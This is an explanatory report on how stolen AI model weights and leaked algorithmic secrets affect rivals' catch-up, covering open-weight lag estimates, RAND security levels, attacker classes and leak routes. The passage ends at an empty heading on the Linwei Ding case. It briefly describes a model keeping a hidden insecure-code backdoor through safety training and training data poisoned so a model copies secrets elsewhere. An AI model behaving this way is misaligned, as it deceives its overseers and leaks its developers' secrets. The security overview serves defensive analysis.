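# Stolen AI model weights and leaked algorithmic secrets: their effect on open-weight models and on how fast rivals catch up

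## What can leak from an AI developer, and how far behind are its rivals now?

Model weights and algorithmic secrets are the two main things that a developer of advanced AI can lose to a rival. The weights are the finished model, a very large file of numbers. The algorithmic secrets are the developer's unpublished methods for building it. Spies, hackers and departing employees can take either one, and either could bring a competitor closer to the leaders. A stolen model could also end up on the public internet, where several companies already publish models for anyone to download. The effect of a theft depends heavily on how far behind the competitor was. As of late 2026, published estimates of that gap range from about three to nine months.

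### What goes into a model, and what a thief can copy

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, lists three main inputs to a modern AI model: compute, data and algorithms. Compute is processing power, which means many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The data are mostly text, code and images. The algorithms determine the model's design and how it learns. During training, the chips process the data and gradually adjust billions of numbers inside the model to improve its predictions. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and work through long problems. All of this requires skilled people, and much of what they know is tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and which documents do not capture.

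Weights and methods are most worth stealing, because a thief can copy them at almost no cost while the owner keeps the original and may never notice. A thief can also copy datasets, but they are bulky and much of the material comes from the public internet anyway. A competitor can hire an engineer away, but that moves the person's skill without duplicating it. A thief cannot copy a data centre, and has to buy or rent chips like everyone else.

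Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run and modify the model without the developer's permission. Most leading companies keep their weights on servers they control and let customers send in questions over the internet. These are called closed models. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that open-weight differs from open source, which refers to the program code. A company can publish the weights and keep its training code and data private. Rivals can also learn from a closed model without taking any file, by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation.

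Algorithmic secrets are harder to pin down. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call them "algorithmic insights" and define them as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve how efficient, capable or deployable an AI system is. They leave out the weights, the raw datasets and anything the whole field already knows. What remains falls into groups by the stage at which developers use it:

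- Training-time insights include new model designs, ways of cleaning data at scale, and scaling laws (rules that predict how performance grows with the size of the model and the amount of data).
- Post-training insights improve a model that already exists, usually at low cost. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training pushes it towards the answers they prefer.
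- Inference insights make a finished model cheaper or faster to run, or get better answers out of it.

Some algorithmic secrets can be explained aloud in a few sentences, while others take tens of thousands of lines of code. They also lose value at different speeds. A trick that three other laboratories will find next month is worth little, but some methods keep their owner ahead for years.

The most useful distinction in the RAND work is between stolen weights and stolen methods. A thief can run stolen weights immediately and adapt them to his own purposes without further research. A stolen method has no immediate use, but he can apply it to the next model he trains and to later ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore describe such insights as the capacity to build frontier AI, and judge some of them strategically more valuable than any single model. In their example, someone who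 had obtained reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors published it would have had no model to run, but could have made every language model he trained from then on much more useful.

To train a model from a stolen recipe, a thief needs chips, data and engineers. Without them, he can do little except sell the recipe to someone better equipped. The value of stolen secrets therefore depends far more on who steals them than the value of stolen weights does.

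Astral Codex Ten's 2026 essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* also distinguishes leaked weights from leaked methods. It argues that people who download today's open-weight models can use them but cannot improve on them, whereas if the algorithms leaked, each downloader could be a frontier laboratory. Both claims are too strong, because downloaders do improve models for particular tasks, and a frontier laboratory needs a data centre as well as algorithms. But the contrast shows why the two leaks are separate problems. They overlap in that weights can themselves reveal some of the innovations that went into them, as the RAND team notes in a footnote.

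### Three lags that people confuse

The frontier is the set of most capable models that exist at a given date, whether or not their makers have released them. A rival's lag is how many months after the frontier it reaches the same capability. This lag limits how much time the rival can save by stealing a model. A company that would have matched the model on its own in four months gains about four months by stealing it today.

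Figures for "the gap" in AI usually refer to one of three quite different lags.

Among the large American developers, rivals are only a short time behind the leading company. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published model scores with their analysis *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026). The scores are on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. Meta's Muse Spark, released on 8 April 2026, scores 155.1. Two models released on 5 February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, score 155.3 and 155.9. Meta was therefore about two months behind on this index, though the exact figure is unreliable because the scores' margins of error are several points wide.

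Another is China's lag behind the United States, which compares the best model from any Chinese developer with the best from any American one. The leading Chinese company changes often. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in November 2025 and found that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release. Five months later, DeepSeek had the most capable Chinese model.

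The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones gets the most attention, and people often quote it as if it were the Chinese lag, because Chinese laboratories have become what the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* calls the global default for open-weight AI. But the two lags cover different sets of models. Some open-weight models are American, and some Chinese models are closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which is available only as an online service. On 3 December 2026 the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind the publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

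The lag that matters for a theft by a company or a state is how far the thief itself trails the developer. The open-weight lag shows what everyone else can already get for free.

### The current measurements

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Edwards and Emberson took the open-weight model with the highest score on the index and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The two dates were four months apart on average, and the average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

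The estimate depends heavily on how "not significantly better" is defined. The two researchers recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. This generous rule gave a lag of four months, which rose to six when they required the open-weight model's central score to be higher than the closed model's. The group's previous estimate, which Epoch AI published in October 2025, was an average lag of three months since January 2023.

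In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking, the only field it examined. The lag was 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The lower end of the new estimate comes from 70 short tasks in skills such as reverse engineering and cryptography, with five attempts at each. On these tasks GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best models of February. The upper end comes from simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. On one of these, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI treats the network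 result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so their true lag may be slightly smaller.

CAISI's figures are less flattering to the followers. In May 2026 CAISI, in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, put that model about eight months behind the American frontier. The method comes from the design of examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θ and each question *j* a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the question is

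p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a question solves it half the time. CAISI's evaluators fitted these values to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, so that old and new models sit on one scale, and then checked when American models had stood where DeepSeek V4 Pro stood now. The answer was GPT-5, from August 2025. On the same scale GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points, which means more than ten times the odds of solving a given task.

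The measured gap depended largely on the choice of benchmarks. On the ones DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 Pro looked level with American models only two months old. CAISI added tests whose questions are not public. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI built, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, and some of the questions may end up in the training data. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, quotes DeepSeek's technical paper as putting V4 about 3 to 6 months behind the frontier, a wider gap than the company's chosen benchmarks suggested.

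By July the best open-weight model was closer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The change from eight months to six may partly reflect different benchmarks, because the July set no longer included the abstract-reasoning test on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had done badly. Later that month UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on hacking, but did not estimate its lag in months. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average in the 32-step network attack, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. On 41 tasks built around real flaws in the Chrome browser's code, it never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, which is the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on 20 tasks on average.

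Estimates published in the autumn differ. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied a hacking-only version of Epoch's index to GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the Chinese lag might grow to nine months because the United States had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese firms and American companies had made distillation harder. That figure is a projection and has not been measured. The article also started from Mozilla's estimate of three to six months for open-weight models, so it conflates the open-weight lag with the Chinese lag. Raschka's figure of 93 days appeared a few days later.

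### Why the estimates differ

Several evaluators tested GLM-5.2 within a few weeks, so their estimates of its lag can be compared fairly. The shortest comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), an online tracker that uses the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

| Test | Closed model at the same level | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
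| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Hacking benchmarks (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| All subjects (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

The choice of test alone can double a model's measured lag. The lag seems larger on long tasks that a model must finish unaided than on short ones, and larger on private tests than on public ones. It also varies with the subject tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

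The measured lag of open-weight models depends on the date of measurement. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind by Raschka's count. On 3 December it was 93 days behind because 29 days had passed. The lag grows by a day every day and drops when someone publishes a better open-weight model, so an average over several months, like Epoch's, will normally exceed a figure taken on the day of a release.

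Comparisons across years are even less reliable. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to the period when it was written, and that judging all models in history by a single set of benchmarks is a mistake. Claims that the gap has steadily narrowed or widened since 2023 therefore deserve some suspicion.

A lag in months also doesn't show how far apart two models are in ability. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, and yaroslavvb notes that the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. In November, after Artificial Analysis had changed its method, Tom's Hardware reported scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. All of these measurements describe past results, so they don't establish how long an open-weight model will need to reach 65.

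### Unreleased models

Evaluators can compare only the models they have access to, which excludes some frontier models. Edwards and Emberson warn that the leading companies do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached given scores privately well before those scores became public.

Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in August. The published lag is four months, but the lag behind the frontier is seven. A thief who copied the weights in January would have had the capability seven months before the public could download a comparable model. Followers may also delay releasing finished models, which reduces the error when comparing two companies, but people who depend on downloads still wait the full seven months. Outsiders seldom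 learn how long a developer held a model before releasing it, so they can't reliably correct the published figures.

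## How can model weights be stolen, and how well are they protected?

To copy a model, a thief has to reach one of the machines that hold its weights, and a large developer has many of them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels that have become the usual measure of how well a company guards those machines. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 5 would plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of how AI might develop, put the leading American start-ups at level 2. The public evidence since then is patchy, and little of it suggests these companies could keep out a determined state.

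### Where the weights sit

RAND distinguishes five settings in which a developer has to protect a model. During training, the weights sit on a large cluster of chips. Researchers then work with copies of the trained model, for instance to train it further. Employees use it inside the company, servers run it for customers over the internet, and sometimes another organisation runs it on its own machines. In that last setting, the developer also depends on the other organisation's security. A developer that rents its chips also relies on the cloud company's physical security. Copies on employees' laptops add to the problem, so from level 2 upwards RAND wants companies to keep weights on servers only.

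Model weights are hard to protect because chips have to read them for every answer the model gives. Encryption protects the weights in storage or in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by having the chip decrypt the weights only inside a sealed area that even the machine's administrators cannot read. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use.

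The size of a frontier model's weights makes them harder to steal, but less so than one might expect. The weights take up terabytes, which is too much to memorise or email. Dean uses a theft rate of about 2 terabytes a month, or roughly 0.8 megabytes per second, which is about the same as one high-definition video stream. A busy data centre could send out that much extra data unnoticed unless somebody was watching for it.

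One defence is to cap how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A model's answers are mostly text, which takes up very little space, so in principle a tight cap would slow a thief far more than a customer. RAND includes hardware-enforced caps at level 4, but its experts disagreed heatedly about them. Some thought a cap would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate users, while others thought it would fail to stop thieves and severely disrupt normal use.

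### Who might try, and how

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. With their help, it sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation.

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyist | 1, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hacker | 1, broadly capable | Weeks | Up to $10,000 |
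| 3 | Criminal syndicate, industrial spies or an insider | 10 | Months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Intelligence agency on a standard operation | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

Although a disgruntled employee has far less than $1 million to spend, RAND puts insiders in class 3 because they start with access that outsiders have to work to get, and because stopping them costs a company about as much as stopping a syndicate.

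The budgets probably understate what states can do. A state that has already paid half a million dollars to find or buy a software flaw can reuse it on the next target for very little, so a security team that counts the full price each time may underestimate the chance of an attack. RAND also estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 class 4 operations a year, whereas class 5 covers only the few operations they care about most. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes the staff of such an operation as hackers, saboteurs, surveillance specialists, logistics people and human agents, who can attack from several directions for years.

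RAND lists 38 attack methods in nine categories. It included a method if it found evidence that someone had used the method successfully, if several experts reported unpublished cases, or if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely. For each method, the experts estimated how likely one attempt is to succeed, on a scale from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (over 80%). The table gives one general example from each category.

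| Category | Example | Amateurs (class 1) | Criminals and insiders (class 3) | Top state operations (class 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Using a software flaw that nobody has reported | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Misusing credentials | Tricking an employee into giving access | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining access control | Using a flaw in the login system itself | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Bypassing security | Finding a less well guarded copy | 2 | 3 | 5 |
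| AI-specific attacks | Using a flaw in machine-learning software | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Unusual access to data or networks | Tapping communications | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Physical access | Planting a small device | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Supply chain | Compromising a supplier's product | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Human intelligence | Bribing an employee | 1 | 4 | 5 |

These scores are for attacks on an average technology company with level 1 security, and an attempt counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights. A score of 5 for tricking employees therefore doesn't mean that criminals can steal a frontier model four times out of five.

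A real theft usually needs several steps. If it takes three and each works 60% of the time, the whole attempt succeeds with probability 0.6³, or about 22%. An attacker who can make five separate attempts will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.78⁵, or about 70%. This calculation assumes that the defender learns nothing from the failures, so it is too pessimistic for an alert company. It still explains why RAND treats persistence as such an advantage, and why it warns that heavy spending against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. For example, excellent encryption does not help if a forgotten copy of the weights sits on a badly protected server.

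Many of the methods are cheap or mundane. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, more than two years after a fix became available.

Other attacks are realistic only for states. Getting an agent hired by the target, for example, scores 1 for criminals, 3 for a standard state operation and 5 for a top-priority one. The experts mostly agreed about conventional hacking. They differed widely about physical break-ins, human agents and compromised suppliers, which have had less public research, but they agreed that insiders are a serious risk.

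### The five security levels

Each of RAND's security levels is a list of measures that should stop a matching class of attacker. Level 1 is ordinary good practice, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and recording who opens sensitive files. At level 2, the company applies these practices everywhere, keeps track of every copy of the weights and pays outsiders to test its defences. These measures should stop most opportunistic professional attackers. They do not protect against the company's own staff, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a company at this level.

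Level 3 adds protection against insiders. The company stores its weights centrally, and employees can use them only through software that makes copying difficult. The most sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. Because attackers may know of flaws that the company doesn't, RAND also requires two independent layers of security, so that one still holds if the other fails. It requires four layers at level 4 and eight at level 5.

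From level 4 upwards, the company builds its most critical protections into hardware instead of relying on software. At level 5, it disconnects the weights from the outside world, except for the copies that serve customers, and controls transfers so strictly that even an authorised person could not carry much data out of the room. RAND wrote in 2024 that no company could yet reach this level and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built facilities for running trained models at level 5 with one-way data links, though the design restricts connectivity and keeps the software fixed.

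Not every developer needs level 5. Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 study, told AI Frontiers that even a government crash programme to build advanced AI would need level 5 only against a highly capable adversary with its own AI project, such as China. That is the kind of adversary people worry about for the companies at the frontier in late 2026.

RAND's experts largely agreed on what levels 1 and 2 require, but they agreed less about the upper levels. On defences against states, some thought the level 3 measures would already stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation.

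They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a company can secure its weights only by cutting that number to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Interfaces that resist copying would ease the conflict by letting hundreds of researchers work with a model without being able to take its weights.

### Where the developers stand

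Dean makes RAND's levels more precise for weights by adding a deadline and a probability. A company is at a given level if it has a 95% chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing its frontier weights in under two months. Some deadline makes sense because rivals are only months behind and would soon catch up anyway.

Even with a 95% chance of stopping each attempt, the risk of theft adds up over repeated attempts. If a company only just meets the definition and faces a new, independent attempt every two months, its chance of getting through a year without a theft is 0.95⁶, or about 74%.

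Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 in December 2024, mainly because of the risk from insiders, and thought Google might be at level 3. He assumed about 1,000 employees at the leading companies could interact with the weights in their daily research, while some of RAND's experts demanded a number in the low tens. He expected the start-ups to stay at level 2 until 2026, when their models would become useful enough in AI research to make tighter security worth the inconvenience. In the scenario, China steals the most advanced American model in early 2027. Moving from level 3 to level 5 after the theft takes about a year, even as a top government priority.

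These ratings are informed guesses. The figure of 1,000 employees is an assumption, and Dean infers the companies' security from their size, age and incentives, not from inspecting their systems. He also draws on anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops. He reports a strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030, and takes this as a sign that current security is far from good enough to stop a state. The attendees know the subject, but they are probably more inclined than most to take the threat seriously. The poll also measures only their expectations, so it cannot confirm what security any particular company has in place.

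The evidence from 2026 is more concrete, but most of it is about parts of the companies other than the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote in July that the measures at the lower levels match good industry practice, which most frontier developers "might already be implementing". They also wrote that companies could probably start putting the level 3 measures for algorithmic secrets in place now. Neither statement is about a named company, and a developer may well protect its weights better than its methods.

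*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a November 2026 Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, includes accounts from both OpenAI and its critics. A spokesperson said the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. OpenAI also said that its main code repository does not contain model weights, that it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict access controls, and that it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools.

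Five people familiar with OpenAI said its security was so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive technical information fairly easily. Three said the company had not regularly checked tools such as sandboxes, the closed-off environments where researchers test new models. According to one source, OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security in August.

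If OpenAI does keep its weights apart from its code, that removes one of the easier ways to steal them. But RAND's level 3 calls for much more than separate storage, and a company's statement that it wants to stop certain attackers doesn't show that it can.

Outsiders have tested the companies' defences. In July, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and gained access to some internal systems, including the main code repository. OpenAI thanked them for sharing their findings and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk.

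In late October a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached internal chat channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic gave a narrower account, saying the data included some business contacts and basic user records.

The Indian Express reports no loss of weights in either case. Both cases still matter for weight security because an attacker may have to pass through a company's network to reach the weights, and RAND's levels cover that whole network. Three researchers with a commercial AI model are much closer to class 2 or 3 than to a state. The Hacktron break-in suggests that RAND's 2024 scores are now too low for small teams. RAND marked its scores for AI-specific attacks and for tricking employees as liable to change very quickly.

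Level 2 still looks like a fair guess for the start-ups' networks as a whole, though the weights themselves may be at level 3. This evidence doesn't support a higher rating.

### Few known thefts

Despite this weak security, few models are known to have been stolen. Reuters journalist Alper reported around 1 October 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had described many cases of Chinese companies distilling their models, but that few cases of stolen weights were known (*Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*). In 2024, RAND counted one, arguably two, irreversible leaks of leading models, citing Meta and Mistral.

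Alper reported on letters from Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in Congress and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China. Khanna asked the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their weights. He also asked what they do to prevent it. He believes a single theft by China could eliminate the American lead. The companies and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to Reuters.

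A theft enters the public record only if the company notices it and someone discloses it, and neither is certain. RAND notes that most advanced intruders, the kind that states employ, stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company has commercial reasons to keep quiet about a theft, and a state that wants to use a stolen model in secret has good reason not to publish it.

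How much comfort to take from the silence depends on how likely a theft would be to come out. Write *t* for the probability that someone gave to a theft before looking at the record, and *d* for the probability that a theft would have become public by now. After finding no report of one, the probability should fall to

*t*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *td*)

Someone who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a state has the weights of a leading American model should lower that estimate because no such theft has been publicly reported. The estimate should fall to about 9% if nine in ten thefts become public, but only to 47% if one in ten does. RAND's interviews suggest that the second case is closer for the best state operations. Less skilled thieves, and those who want to sell or publish what they take, are easier to detect, so the short list of known thefts is better evidence that criminals have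 seldom succeeded than that states have.

Reports of distillation are also weak evidence that Chinese companies don't have the weights of the best American models. A company that had them would have less need to collect the models' answers through ordinary access. But a state might well keep a stolen model from its own companies, and a company with an old model's weights might still want the new one's answers.

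Some insiders are far more alarmed. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic until September 2026, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He also criticised the companies for vetting their staff far less than defence contractors do. The article gives no evidence for the 90% figure, and a spy employed at either company may still have no way to copy the weights.

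Khanna asked the companies about attempted thefts as well as successful ones, and their answers could provide better evidence than the public record does. If the companies disclosed how many intruders they had caught and how close each one came to the weights, outsiders could start to judge the defences, although the answers would cover only the attempts that someone noticed.

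## How do algorithmic secrets leak?

Unlike a model's weights, an algorithmic secret can leak through an employee's memory, a screenshot or an answer to a question at a conference. Some of these leaks are crimes and others are legal, and a developer often cannot tell whether it has lost a secret or a rival found the same method on its own. In the best-documented theft, an engineer took thousands of pages from Google, but prosecutors did not show that anyone had built anything with them.

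### What makes a secret easy to lose

One example from each of the three groups that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish gives an idea of how much algorithmic secrets vary:

- **Training.** The "Chinchilla" result of 2022 concerned how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more data. Its authors found that developers had been building models too large and training them on too little text. The finding fits in a sentence, though it took a great many training runs to establish.
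- **Post-training.** Low-rank adaptation is a cheap way to adjust a trained model. A square block of weights with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers. Instead of changing all of them, the method trains two thin strips of numbers and adds their product to the block. If the strips are 8 numbers wide, that means training only 65,536 numbers, or 256 times fewer.
- **Inference.** FlashAttention rearranges one of the main calculations inside a model so that the chip moves less data in and out of memory. The model gives essentially the same answers faster. Here a thief would want the code as well as the idea, because the gain depends on careful low-level programming.

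All three are public now because their inventors published them. The RAND team names four properties that affect how easily a secret leaks and two more that affect its value to a thief.

| Property | What it means | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How much a thief has to copy | Easier to lose if it fits in a few sentences |
| Access | How many employees need it for their work | Easier to lose if many teams use it |
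| Medium | Where it exists: code, documents, people's heads | Easier to lose if it exists in several places |
| Observability | Whether outsiders can infer it from the product | Easier to lose if the product's behaviour gives it away |
| Transferability | Whether it works on other models and chips | Worth more if it works almost anywhere |
| Shelf life | How long until rivals find it or something replaces it | Worth more if that takes years |

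Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong link between an algorithmic secret's value and how easy it is to defend. Models differ in this respect, because the most valuable ones also tend to be the bulkiest, which makes them easier to defend. Their example of a valuable but compact secret is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Participants in their workshop said an idea that compact could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

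Most secrets also exist in several forms at once. In RAND's example, an imaginary company has found a much cheaper way to train models. A researcher on another team asks how the recipe depends on the training data. A colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and the researcher saves a copy on her laptop. A thief now needs to break into only one of these people's accounts. Suppose 50 people can read the channel and each has an independent 1% chance of losing control of their account in a given year. The chance that at least one of them loses control that year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%.

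### One kilobyte against two terabytes

Dean, in his supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, tries to quantify how little a thief needs. He imagines ranking everything sensitive that a leading developer wrote down in the past month by usefulness and taking the top 10 kilobytes of text. He defines the developer's security as having failed if a thief gets one kilobyte of that, which is about 170 words of English, or roughly a minute of reading aloud. The weights, by comparison, are about 2 terabytes.

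Dean writes that stealing secrets takes "around a million times" less bandwidth than stealing weights. His own figures give a much larger ratio:

2 TB ÷ 1 KB = (2 × 10¹²) ÷ 10³ = 2 × 10⁹

That is a ratio of two billion. The ratio would be about a million if the thief took a whole program, since 50,000 lines of code at 40 characters each come to 2 megabytes. A cap on outgoing data that would seriously delay the theft of weights would still hardly slow the theft of code, and it would not stop anyone from revealing a secret in conversation.

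The 10-kilobyte figure is an assumption. Nobody has measured how much of a developer's advantage fits into a few pages, and the amount surely varies. A paragraph would have been enough to convey the Chinchilla finding, but it would reveal little about a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code.

Dean also estimates how many people could pass such a paragraph on. He assumes that about 1,000 employees of the leading American company had broad access to its methods in 2024, rising to about 2,000 in 2026, and that they could probably reproduce secrets from memory. He then supposes that 0.5% of them, or five in 1,000, leak to the other side, which is roughly the rate of spies he gives for the most important staff of the Manhattan Project. If each employee independently had a 0.5% chance of being a spy, the chance that 1,000 employees included no spies would be 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or less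 than 1%.

I would not put much weight on a rate borrowed from a wartime weapons programme.

A commercial laboratory vets its staff less strictly, but its employees can also leave and sell their skills openly. Dean's conclusion holds if there is even one leak, though, and he thinks a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might secure one.

### What worried the experts

To find out how such leaks might happen, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten sent in written assessments. The team also held eight interviews. It ended up with 44 attack methods, of which 38 came from RAND's earlier study of weights. The six new ones are:

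- former employees who take their knowledge with them
- elicitation, in which a spy draws out secrets through seemingly innocent conversation
- watching or listening from outside the building
- hidden cameras or microphones inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- tampering with training data so that a model later copies secrets to a less protected place

Most of these routes matter because people can see, hear or remember a method. A hidden microphone is of little use for stealing weights, but it can record a research meeting. The RAND report cites the carved wooden seal that the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow in 1945. It contained a listening device that the Americans did not find until 1952.

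The threat from tampered training data is more speculative. Anthropic researchers have shown that a model can keep a hidden behaviour through safety training, in their case writing insecure code when the year changes. The RAND team gives no example of a model being used to steal a method this way.

The experts worried most about human sources. A state can bribe, blackmail or seduce an employee, or train an agent to apply for a job. They were also concerned about ordinary indiscretion, because AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly and may not realise which technical details their employer considers secret.

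The experts rated several methods as feasible even for amateurs, including tricking staff and exploiting exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees or compromised open-source software. These methods take little skill because they rely on the defender's mistakes. The company's own AI tools are another risk, since a coding assistant that can read the entire codebase may reveal one team's secrets to an employee on another.

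The five-point ratings are less precise than they look, because the RAND team derived them by combining experts' yes-or-no answers about feasibility. A high score therefore means that the experts agreed an attack was feasible, not that it usually works. The panel included three specialists in human intelligence but only one in AI research, so it was better placed to judge how spies operate than which secrets are worth stealing. The workshop also took place more than a year before Hacktron's AI-assisted break-in at OpenAI, so technical break-ins may now deserve more weight than they received.

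### Leaks that break no law

Rivals can learn a great deal without stealing anything. American trade-secret law forbids acquiring a secret through theft, bribery or a breach of confidence, but it allows a competitor to discover the same method independently or work it out from a product it obtained lawfully.

Hiring is probably the hardest legal route to control. California, where many leading American developers are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. A new employer can therefore gain a researcher's skill and experience, including tacit knowledge. Researchers also remember which experiments failed, and the RAND team tracked the value of knowing what does not work as one of the themes in its discussions.

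Departing employees still owe their old employer confidentiality, and the law can protect a specific secret even if they carry it only in their heads. In practice, the boundary between a secret and general skill is blurred. The Wire China quotes a 2022 exchange in which a Chinese businessman asked the Google engineer Linwei Ding whether an internal Google library was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were, but that knowledge was no longer confidential after a person left the job. His answer oversimplified the law, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that former employees may not recognise which parts of their knowledge are proprietary.

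Companies publish some methods deliberately. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and DeepSeek described how it trained its V3 and R1 models in public technical reports. A speaker who reveals too much in a talk may break a promise to an employer, but a competitor who hears it in the audience has usually done nothing wrong.

A released product can also reveal how its makers built it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as an idea that outsiders easily noticed and reverse-engineered. A model's speed and test scores may offer clues about its design. Researchers with ordinary customer access have recovered one component of OpenAI models, the matrix that links words to the model's internal numbers. A training trick that leaves no obvious trace in the product is much harder to discover this way.

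These routes limit what a theft is worth, since a rival may soon learn the same method legally.

### The Linwei Ding case

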